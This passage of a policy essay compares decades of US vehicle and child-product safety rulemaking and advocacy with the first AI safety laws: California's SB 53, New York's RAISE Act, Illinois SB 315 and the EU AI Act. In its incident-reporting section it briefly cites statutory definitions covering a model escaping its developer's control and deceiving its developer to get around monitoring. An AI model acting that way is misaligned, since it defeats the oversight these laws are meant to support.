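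The truck rule provides a better argument for waiting. NHTSA had received 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked when nothing was in the way, with some stopping completely in a traffic lane. Land Line argues that a delay is useful when it stops the government from requiring faulty equipment. That seems right, but NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2023 and had not finished it by late 2026. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reports that the government planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026, almost three years after the trucking industry could have started preparing for a final rule under the original deadline.

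In late October 2026, NHTSA also announced plans for a committee to negotiate new tyre standards, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). In negotiated rulemaking, the agency and the affected groups try to agree on a draft before the agency proposes it. This may prevent lawsuits, but it resembles how the Consumer Product Safety Commission had outside groups draft its early standards, which was slow and did not prevent a court challenge to the pool-slide standard.

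### The 2008 reform and section 104

After the toy recalls of 2007, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. The House approved the final text by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3, and President Bush signed it on 14 August 2008. Much of it dealt with enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act let the commission, rather than the company, choose between repair, replacement and refund, and required it to refuse imports from companies that ignored its inspection and record-keeping requirements. The act also raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from $1.825 million to $15 million.

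For some hazards, Congress set requirements itself instead of waiting for the commission to write a rule. It wrote limits on lead in children's products into the statute and made the industry's voluntary toy standard mandatory.

Section 104 deals with durable products for infants and toddlers, including cribs, strollers, walkers and high chairs. Congress named it after Danny Keysar, a 16-month-old boy who died in 1998 when a portable crib collapsed around his neck. The manufacturer had recalled the crib five years earlier, but it was still in use at his childcare home. The section therefore requires manufacturers to include registration cards, so that they can contact owners about a recall. It also changed how the commission makes rules for these products:

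1. The commission consults manufacturers, consumer groups and outside experts, and assesses the existing voluntary standard.
2. It proposes a mandatory rule that is substantially the same as the voluntary standard, or stricter if that would reduce the risk further.
3. It takes public comments in the ordinary way and issues the final rule.

The commission had to start within a year and then issue rules for at least two types of product every six months until it had covered them all. It did not have to make most of the findings that Congress had added in 1981, such as that its rule was the least burdensome remedy. A good voluntary standard, which for most products prevents the commission from making a rule, serves under section 104 as the first draft of the rule.

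### How much the procedure explains

| | Full 1981 procedure | Section 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules issued by the end of 2018 | At most about 15 | 22 |
| Years since the law | 37 | 10 |
| Rules per year | 0.4 | About 2 |

The commission thus made rules about five times as fast under section 104. But by August 2014, it had issued only 13 of the 20 rules the schedule called for.

Infant bath seats allow a closer comparison because the commission tried to regulate them both with and without the simpler procedure. These seats hold a baby upright in the bath, and babies drowned when the seats tipped over or the babies slipped out. Consumer groups petitioned for a ban in 2000. The commission published an advance notice in 2001 and a proposed rule in December 2003, under an older law on hazardous substances that required similar findings. It never made that rule final. It started again under section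 104 in September 2009 and finished in nine months. The rules for cribs took five months from proposal to final version.

Factors besides procedure probably explain part of the difference. By 2009 the commission also had more money and staff, parents were angry, and Congress was watching. Few companies want to campaign publicly against safer cribs, and nobody can argue that a baby has chosen to accept the risk, as some woodworkers argued about their own use of table saws.

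Existing voluntary standards also explain part of the speed. The standards body ASTM International had already written specifications for many nursery products, so the commission started with most of the technical work done. NHTSA was similarly fast in 1967, when it could base its first standards on existing ones. But a voluntary standard alone does not make rulemaking fast. Table saws had one too, and under the 1981 procedure manufacturers could use it to argue against any rule.

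The commission completed a section 104 rule on inclined sleepers even though it wanted to go well beyond the industry's standard. In April 2017 it proposed a rule based largely on a voluntary standard that allowed babies to sleep at an angle. After learning more about the deaths, it proposed much stricter requirements in 2019. The final rule of June 2021 in effect ended sales of these sleepers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it the next year. The process took more than four years, far longer than for bath seats or cribs, but the commission spent more than twenty years on table saws without issuing a final rule.

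The number of rules is also a poor measure of how many children they protected. Baby walker injuries, mostly from falls down stairs, sent about 20,650 young children to emergency departments in 1990 and about 3,200 in 2003. During that period the commission relied on warnings and a voluntary standard that required walkers to stop at the edge of a step. Average annual injuries were 23 per cent lower in the four years after the mandatory rule of 2010 than in the four years before. The rule probably helped, but most of the decline came before it. Section 104 adds most where the voluntary standard is weak or where importers ignore it, since the commission can stop a shipment that breaks a mandatory rule.

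### The retreat of 2011

The 2008 law also required manufacturers to have children's products tested by independent laboratories. A large toy company could spread the cost over a million toys, but someone who sewed dolls at home might pay more for the tests than a batch would earn. The lead limits applied to goods already in shops and warehouses, so charity shops and libraries worried about what they could still sell or lend. Makers of small off-road motorcycles for children objected to lead limits on engine parts that nobody was likely to eat. The commission had little freedom to make exceptions because Congress had written the limits itself. The commission repeatedly postponed enforcing some of the testing requirements.

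In August 2011 Congress relaxed the law, with only two House members voting against the change. It exempted most second-hand children's products and children's off-road vehicles from the lead limits, and applied the strictest limit only to goods made after that limit took effect. It also told the commission to find cheaper ways of testing. Companies with annual sales of up to $1 million could ask for simpler tests, or none, for a product if they made no more than 7,500 units of it.

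Some of these changes corrected mistakes that a slower rulemaking might have prevented, because the commission would have received comments from small manufacturers before the limits took effect. The changes also allowed some children's products to be sold without independent testing, even though small manufacturers can use contaminated materials as easily as large ones.

Congress left section 104 largely intact. It gave small companies no relief from testing cribs or other durable nursery products, and it made the rules easier to keep up to date. When ASTM revises a standard that the commission has adopted, the new version becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the commission finds that it does not improve safety.

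## What safety advocates did after the laws passed

Parents and safety groups sued in 2013 to get the rear-camera rule that Congress had ordered five years earlier. A handful of small organisations had been pressing the safety agencies like this since 1970. They did best when they could concentrate on a single decision and see the evidence behind it. They had much less influence over the agencies' budgets and the number of investigations the agencies opened.

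### The organisations and their money

Ralph Nader and Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, founded the Washington-based Center for Auto Safety in 1970 to watch NHTSA and the car makers. Nader founded Public Citizen a year later. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Public Citizen*, the group's six divisions include one for auto safety, one that follows Congress and one for lawsuits.

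Insurance executives and consumer leaders set up Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in 1989. Nader (2023), in *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety*, traces its origin to 1988, when the insurance industry lost a California referendum to consumer advocates and some executives wanted to look better to their customers. Insurers still fund the group and share its board with consumer leaders.

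All these groups are tiny compared with the companies they watch. The Center spent about $552,000 in the year to June 2015, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for Auto Safety*, and about $557,000 in 2024, which is a cut after inflation. ProPublica's *Center For Auto Safety Inc* shows income of $222,000 in 2024. At that rate its net assets would last about three years, though its income has varied widely in the past. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety is better off. It had eight employees in 2021 and revenue of $2.51 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Advocates For Highway And Auto Safety*.

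Groups founded by bereaved families often have even fewer resources. Steve Owings started Road Safe America after his son died in a crash with a truck. He told the trade magazine Overdrive that volunteers, including himself, do all the work. The group's revenue in 2014 was $180,019. On household products, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Consumers League often lead coalitions of smaller groups, as they did when opposing the recent commission nominees.

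### Comments, petitions, testimony and publicity

By commenting on a proposed rule, advocates could point out a flaw before the agency committed itself. According to Albaum, Nader warned at Brock Adams's April 1977 hearing on passive restraints that car companies might collude to meet the rule with automatic belts instead of airbags. Adams's rule allowed the belts anyway, because the 1966 Act made it hard to require a particular technology. Manufacturers later chose belts for nearly all their cars, though nothing suggests that they needed to collude to pick the cheaper option.

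Petitions could lead NHTSA to do work it had not planned. Nader asked the agency to investigate wheels that were failing on General Motors pickups, and it settled for a recall of 50,000 trucks with camper bodies. He challenged the settlement in 1970 and won an order reopening the investigation. NHTSA eventually obtained the recall of all 200,000 trucks with those wheels. Ditlow, then executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, argues in *Statement of Clarence M. Ditlow* (2010) that one of the agency's leading enforcement cases would never have happened otherwise. He was hardly neutral, but the fourfold increase in recalled trucks is strong evidence for his claim.

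In 1974 Congress wrote into law the right to petition NHTSA for a defect investigation. An appeals court ruled in 1988 that judges could not review the agency's refusals, so it could turn down a petition with little risk. Ditlow counted only two lawsuits over such refusals in the preceding 23 years, which suggests that court review had taken up little of the agency's time.

Petitions for new rules were easier to sidestep. In January 2016 the Center, the group Consumer Watchdog and the former NHTSA administrator Joan Claybrook asked for a rule on automatic emergency braking. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, the agency announced a voluntary agreement with 22 car makers that March without answering the petition. NHTSA didn't issue a binding standard until 2024, after Congress had ordered one. Advocates also sued over the unanswered petition in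 November 2016, and in August 2017 they sued over a missed deadline for rear seat-belt reminders.

Advocates also asked Congress to give NHTSA more money. On 19 May 2010 Ditlow told a Senate committee that the agency should get $500 million a year, when its vehicle safety budget was less than $200 million. He also wanted it to own a test laboratory, because it was renting space at a Honda-owned site that car makers used. The lobbying seems to have achieved little, since NHTSA's funding for rulemaking was lower in 2021 than in 2012 after inflation.

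The same testimony included wording for congressional staff to put into the bill that would require public minutes of the agency's meetings with manufacturers during investigations. Advocates also worked to protect an existing rule in Congress. In 1977 they formed a coalition with insurers and medical organisations to defend Adams's passive-restraint rule against a congressional veto. The veto resolution had 162 co-sponsors in the House, but a House committee narrowly voted to shelve it two days before the deadline, and the Senate defeated it 65 to 31.

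Nader was particularly good at getting publicity. A biographer quoted in Daugherty's History.com article calls 1969 to 1976 his "golden age", when he could phone a national newspaper and see his issue on the front page the next day. Ditlow explained that companies feared publicity more than the regulator because NHTSA's maximum fine in 2010 was $16.4 million, while a widely reported defect could cost a manufacturer billions in lost sales and brand damage. But by Ditlow's count, only one or two defects a decade got that much attention.

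Insurers supplied some of the expertise that consumer groups lacked. In 1981, for example, they provided a cost-benefit analysis by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, which NHTSA had to answer in detail.

### Joan Claybrook at NHTSA

In 1977, President Carter put Joan Claybrook, a safety advocate, in charge of NHTSA. She had worked at the agency from 1966 to 1970 and then for Nader, running Congress Watch, Public Citizen's lobbying division. But she reported to Adams, who made the most important decision of her term.

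Claybrook recommended phasing in mandatory passive restraints from September 1980, but Adams chose September 1981. According to Albaum, Claybrook later said that Adams's staff had worried about the effect on his planned 1980 Senate campaign, while two other senior NHTSA officials thought manufacturers needed the extra year. On Claybrook's schedule, the first cars covered by the rule would have been on sale two months before Reagan's election. His appointees could still have revoked the rule, but manufacturers would already have paid for its first stage.

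Claybrook publicly supported Adams's schedule, and Nader turned against her. In *Portrait of a Citizen Activist Turned Bureaucrat*, Nader said Claybrook could hire or fire only ten of the agency's more than 800 employees. The secretary's office had stopped her from hiring an investigator to examine the defects programme and from holding monthly news conferences. Nader argued that she should resign because she was lending credibility to a bad decision and could achieve more outside government. He also said that neither she nor Adams was likely to be in office to enforce the rule when it fell due in late 1981.

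Nader was right about the date. His case for Claybrook's resignation was weaker, because she could still do useful work where she didn't need the secretary to overrule an industry. In August 1977, after receiving 71 complaints, NHTSA announced an investigation of rusting Fiats, including a model the company had already recalled (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Fiat Investigation*, 1977). Claybrook also assigned one person full-time to promoting child safety seats, and the agency issued a stronger standard for the seats at the end of 1979.

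The work on child safety had visible results. NHTSA encouraged Tennessee to pass a child-restraint law, which took effect at the start of 1978. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that child-seat use there rose from 8 to 29 per cent, even though the law exempted children on a parent's lap. By 1980, more than 30 other states were considering similar laws.

Claybrook had less success with airbags. She wrote to 875 owners of vehicle fleets and found potential demand for 39,000 airbag cars, but she could not make manufacturers build them. In September 1979 General Motors postponed its airbags, saying tests had shown a risk to children sitting too close. Claybrook set up a team of experts to investigate but told reporters that the problem was "very narrow". GM had changed its position on airbags before, so she had reason to be suspicious, but children's deaths in the 1990s showed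 that the risk was real.

Her successor, Raymond Peck, undid her main achievement within a year by rescinding the passive-restraint requirement. Three senior officials later told Albaum that they had opposed the decision. Peck still travelled to Germany to persuade Mercedes-Benz to sell airbags in the United States, and the company announced in January 1983 that it would. The agency's full-time posts fell from 874 in 1980 to 640 in 1985. The child-seat laws survived because they were state laws, which no federal administrator could repeal.

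### Did advocates slow their own cause?

Critics of the airbag campaign thought advocates should have put more effort into seat belt laws. By the mid-1970s NHTSA was saying that if 70 to 75 per cent of people wore lap and shoulder belts, the belts might provide the same benefits as airbags at a lower cost. In June 1978 Representative Bo Ginn, who said he supported passive restraints, held hearings on belt use. He closed them by complaining of "an aura of defeatism and resignation".

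Claybrook replied that state seat belt laws had almost no chance of passing. Congress had cut off the money for encouraging states to pass them, and surveys in 1975 and 1976 had found that more people opposed them than supported them. Under pressure from Congress, she wrote to every governor in August 1978. Twenty-seven had answered by December, all pessimistically. Airbag supporters at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added that belt laws abroad had cut deaths and serious injuries by only 10 to 20 per cent, even where 65 to 70 per cent of people wore belts.

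This was a fair reading of the politics in 1978 but a weaker excuse for not campaigning, since the child-seat laws showed that states would accept some compulsion if advocates started with a sympathetic group. Still, advocates probably couldn't have won adult belt laws on their own. States began to pass them in large numbers only after Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule gave manufacturers a strong reason to lobby for them. Advocates also had grounds to fear that belt laws would be accepted in place of airbags. At the 1978 hearings, another congressman had already asked about waiving the airbag mandate in any state where 65 per cent of people wore belts.

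A better example of a damaging choice came in late 1980. Claybrook and Senator John Warner, a Republican, negotiated a compromise that would have delayed the passive-restraint standard by a year and applied it to small cars first. In return, the largest manufacturers would have had to offer airbags as an option on at least one line of cars. The Senate approved the plan in September, but the House narrowly rejected it in October and again in December, the second time by three votes.

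Claybrook and Warner then drafted a revised bill, which Senator Howard Metzenbaum blocked. Claybrook asked Nader to help change Metzenbaum's mind. Nader refused because the bill would also have weakened the federal standard for bumpers.

Within a year Peck had rescinded the passive-restraint standard. He could not have rescinded the airbag option if Congress had written it into law, and American buyers could have chosen cars with airbags several years earlier. Nader's help might not have been enough, because the House had already rejected the plan twice. Even so, the chance of passing it seems worth a weaker bumper standard, especially since Reagan had already won the election.

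### What outside monitoring achieved

Safety groups need access to an agency's information to monitor it. Until the early 1980s, according to Ditlow, anyone could read the complaints, manufacturers' submissions and meeting records in NHTSA's investigation files, so safety groups could answer a company's arguments while a case was still open. From the mid-1980s, the agency gradually closed those files to the public.

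In 2000 Congress told NHTSA to collect early warnings of defects from manufacturers, including reports of deaths and injuries. When the Center asked for lists of the agency's follow-up inquiries and files, NHTSA wanted $55,000 in advance. After six months of negotiation it released a list of its inquiries about deaths and injuries. The Center, a small group, compared this list with the companies' summaries and found a serious gap in the agency's work without doing any engineering. Toyota had reported 301 incidents that might involve sudden acceleration, and NHTSA had requested the underlying records for only 16.

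Some important decisions left no public record. In November 1994, NHTSA officials met Chrysler about minivan tailgates that burst open in crashes. Ditlow says the officials told the company that the latch was a safety defect, but agreed to drop their request for a recall and to refuse requests for the crash tests. Advocates learned of this only because an internal Chrysler memo came out in a lawsuit.

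Outsiders could wait a long time for an agency's data. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla, it reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags inflated had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the cars received Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. Randy Whitfield, an outside analyst, asked for the data in February 2017, but he needed a lawyer to get them, and it took 641 days.

Whitfield found that NHTSA had treated missing mileage as zero. This mostly reduced the distance recorded before Autosteer was installed, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59 per cent after installation. Those cars were only 13 per cent of the total and may not have been typical, so the increase does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes. But Whitfield's analysis shows that NHTSA had no sound basis for its claim, which Tesla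 had repeated for more than a year.

Supporters of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety make a much larger claim for its work. A column in Common Dreams quotes a report by the research institute PIRE that links some of the group's work since 1990 to savings of $1.6 trillion. The measures counted in the report include electronic stability control, which manufacturers were already adding to their cars. The group may have helped speed up such rules, but it can't take credit for all the savings.

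NHTSA's enforcement record also suggests that advocates had limited influence over the agency as a whole. Safety Research & Strategies, a firm often critical of NHTSA, counts 123 new defect investigations in 2008, 65 in 2015 and 34 in 2018. The firm suspects that NHTSA had moved some investigations into an informal stage that the public can't see, which would exaggerate the decline. Civil penalties fell from more than $404 million in 2015 to $20,000 in 2018. The firm connects penalties with the party in power, and notes that Republican administrations rarely found many violations worth pursuing. Enforcement fell sharply even though the Center and its allies were watching, petitioning and suing throughout these years.

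## AI safety laws and the bodies that must carry them out

Congress left NHTSA to write vehicle safety standards, and many of its rules arrived late or weakened. The first AI safety laws mostly set out companies' duties in the statutes themselves and require each company to write its own safety plan. Agencies have fewer rules to write, so they have fewer chances to miss a deadline or lose a rule in court. But the American ones don't require any public body to decide how safe an AI model must be.

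### Who and what the laws cover

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models, and their definitions are nearly identical. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

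A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

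Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented it as a law to "both boost innovation and protect public safety". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's law.

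New York's advocates lost a good deal in those changes, which weakened the law before any company had to obey it. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law has no such prohibition, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

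Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, which added compulsory audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the people who audit AI systems.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

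| Law | Main duty | Enforcement and penalties | Start | Left for later | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand information, test models and order withdrawal; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Technical standards; a voluntary code of practice fills the gap | No amount in the Act |
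| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Federal reporting rules the state may accept instead | No appropriation or staff number in the Act |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Forms, charges and any further rules | Large developers pay the running costs; the charging clause sets no amount |
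| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure statements January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Forms, auditing practice and accepted federal rules | Developers pay a fee with their disclosure statements |
| California SB 813 | State sets criteria for approving expert auditors; developers need not use them | Government Operations Agency can suspend or end an approval | Criteria due January 2028 | The criteria themselves | No appropriation or staff number in the Act |
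| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and stay independent of their clients | Government Operations Agency can strike off an auditor or refer the case for prosecution | January 2029 | Registry, fees and optional regulations | Auditors' fees, once the legislature releases them; estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version |

### Duties that need no further rules

SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, had to set up a way to receive reports, but the companies' main duties didn't depend on any regulation. By comparison, almost sixteen years passed between the federal government's first final rule on passive restraints and the first quota that car makers had to meet.

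The statutes in New York and Illinois will also impose their main duties directly. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and describing how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report critical safety incidents. An administration that dislikes these duties would have to repeal them or decline to enforce them. It couldn't leave them unfinished, as Reagan's appointees did with the rules Joan Claybrook had proposed at NHTSA.

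A few parts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) still need an agency to act. The final text bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The office decides the form of the statement and the department calculates the shares, so both have to be ready if companies are to comply on time. The act also includes a section on rulemaking authority, which the office could use to make the duties more precise, though such rules could run into the same delays as NHTSA's.

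California's agency has less room to do this. The only regulations that SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt are ones that accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. The statute also fixes the computing threshold. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it, but only the legislature can change it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, the law won't cover those models until the legislature lowers the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require another law.

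This difference has already mattered a great deal in Europe. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, even though the code of practice explaining how to meet them came out more than two months late. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, relied more heavily on detailed technical standards. Those standards were not ready, so the EU postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

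The comparison is slightly unfair, because the high-risk duties cover many more companies and a much wider range of uses. The duties for general-purpose models also went unenforced for a year, because the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. The Commission has since issued its first binding requests for information, which are an early step in enforcement and don't mean that a company has broken the law.

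### Plans that companies write themselves

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). The law doesn't say which capabilities are too dangerous or which precautions are good enough. A company could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

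New York's law is worded a little more strongly. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" nearly the same subjects, so a page of general principles would be harder to defend there. Neither state requires an official to approve the plan.

The plans become binding once companies publish them. If a company promises to delay a release when a model reaches a certain capability and then releases it anyway, the Attorney General can sue. This is an improvement on a voluntary promise, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to write in terms too vague for anyone to prove a breach. A company can also lawfully weaken its framework, provided that within 30 days of the change it publishes the new version and a justification, which doesn't have to convince anyone.

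There is a good case for starting this way. Researchers are still working out how to test models for dangerous abilities, and the companies know more about their own systems than a state agency does. A legislature that wrote an AI test into law too early might repeat NHTSA's mistake with its first crash-test dummy. California's legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of their reports were consistent or sufficient. SB 53 made that practice a legal minimum, much as NHTSA's later rules required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

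California's fines give large companies little reason to fear a lawsuit. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and much less for the biggest developers. The EU's maximum, by contrast, would be $300 million for a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion. California's SB 53 does not limit the total, but an AI company has only a handful of frameworks and reports to get wrong, whereas a car maker could commit a violation with every car it built. The bad publicity from a lawsuit might hurt an AI company more than the fine, as was often true for car makers.

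The penalties also leave out smaller frontier developers. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model and report critical incidents, but its fines apply only to large frontier developers, as do New York's. A start-up that trains a very powerful model before earning $500 million a year therefore has duties under these laws but does not face their fines for ignoring them.

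### Which incidents a company must report

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
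- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most of this list describes harm that has already happened. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody had been hurt yet, the theft would not meet the first definition. If a model broke into another company's computers and caused $50 million in damage, the incident would probably not meet the second or third, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An agency meant to give early warning of disasters would want to know about both incidents.

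Only the item on deception clearly covers near misses, and it leaves the developer to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk. Two companies could judge the same behaviour differently, and each has an interest in deciding that it was minor.

A narrower definition spares a small office from handling too many trivial reports. But the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 use a wider one, which also covers unauthorised access to a model's weights if it damages property. The state could have extended the reporting duty at least that far without creating much more paperwork for itself.

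The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions. California gives a company 15 days after it discovers an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes how much shorter the 72-hour deadline is. The starting point also matters, because a company in California might claim that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation was complete. That would be harder to argue where the deadline runs from a reasonable belief. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

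Employees may notice problems that their company doesn't report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes similar provisions in Illinois as going beyond California's, but SB 53 already contains the same monthly and quarterly requirements. The firm also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

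These protections cover a narrow group. An engineer who isn't responsible for critical safety risks but happens to find a problem would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

### Confidential reports and the staff to read them

The public will see very little of what companies report. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, along with companies' assessments of the risks from using models internally. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to prevent readers from guessing which company was involved.

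Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report about stolen weights or a weakness in a model's safeguards could help an attacker. The Consumer Product Safety Commission faces similar limits on what it can publish, but Section 6(b) at least sets out a procedure for naming a company and warning the public. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but has no procedure for warning the public about a particular model.

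If outsiders can't read the reports, the quality of the officials who read them matters much more. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each incident report from a developer, but not to investigate it or reply by a certain date. The Act doesn't let the office inspect a company, order it to improve its framework or stop it from using a model. The Attorney General can sue a company, but someone would first need to recognise that a vague report described a serious breach.

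Reports on internal use could be especially valuable, since a company may run a model for months before releasing it. Large developers must send a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". In California the developer chooses that schedule and tells the state, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it, which gives officials some power to refuse an annual schedule.

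SB 53 itself provides no money for this work. Its official digest records "Appropriation: NO", though the legislature can still fund the office through the state budget. The Act delays CalCompute, its plan for public computing facilities, until the legislature provides money for it. The safety duties took effect without such a condition, so companies must send their reports even if the state hasn't hired anyone qualified to read them.

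New York has a better arrangement on paper. Its financial regulator will house a separate office for the Act, and large frontier developers will pay the office's full cost. This could protect it from budget cuts like those that shrank the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But the clause that charges developers doesn't set a minimum number of staff or require technical experts, so a governor who wanted a weak office could keep it small and charge them less.

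Companies of this size could easily fund a serious office. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running a system for enrolling AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and a different task. Even so, if five developers split $10 million equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

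### Audits and auditors

Illinois relies on private auditors to check what state officials can't. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes.

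The auditor examines the company's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. This would catch a company that ignored its own plan, but one that faithfully followed a weak plan could still pass, because the statute doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company also keeps considerable control over the audit. For security or confidentiality, it can make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. It publishes a redacted version of the final report and sends the same version to the state. Under the Act, officials who ask for access to the report also receive it "with redactions", although another clause refers to unredacted copies in the state's possession. Illinois officials may therefore have to argue about whether they can read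 the full report.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a tougher proposal from Anthropic, one of the companies these laws regulate. Under the proposal, independent evaluators would examine the most capable models, assess the risks themselves and be largely free to publish criticism. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the power to block the release of models that failed safety tests, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. Anthropic might benefit from rules that its competitors found harder to meet, and supporting an idea is easier than supporting a particular bill. But the proposal weakens the argument that developers could not tolerate anything stricter than Illinois's audit.

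An Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety. Accountants have had generations to agree on how to audit a company's finances, but nobody has comparable experience auditing frontier AI. Until auditors develop common methods, two competent firms could examine the same company and reach different results.

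California is trying to deal with this by regulating auditors. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. But the Act expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not approve the auditors.

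The June 2026 version of SB 813 was much more ambitious than the final law. It would have created a state AI safety commission by July 2027 to write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for safety beyond that minimum. The final law has neither the commission nor the duty to write those standards. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and accepted the final one by 37 to 0. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework", which may be true but gives readers little idea of what was removed.

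Legislators also weakened its companion, AB 1405, before it became law. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have required auditors to enrol from January 2027, but the final law delays this until 2029. The earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, whereas the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a well-paid job at an AI company as soon as the company's audit was finished.

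California may need the extra time to build a registry for a profession that barely exists. But Illinois's first audits can begin a year before that registry opens. If those auditors adopt lax practices, California may end up fitting its rules to them, much as the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to defer to standards that industry bodies had already written.

### Federal attempts to override the states

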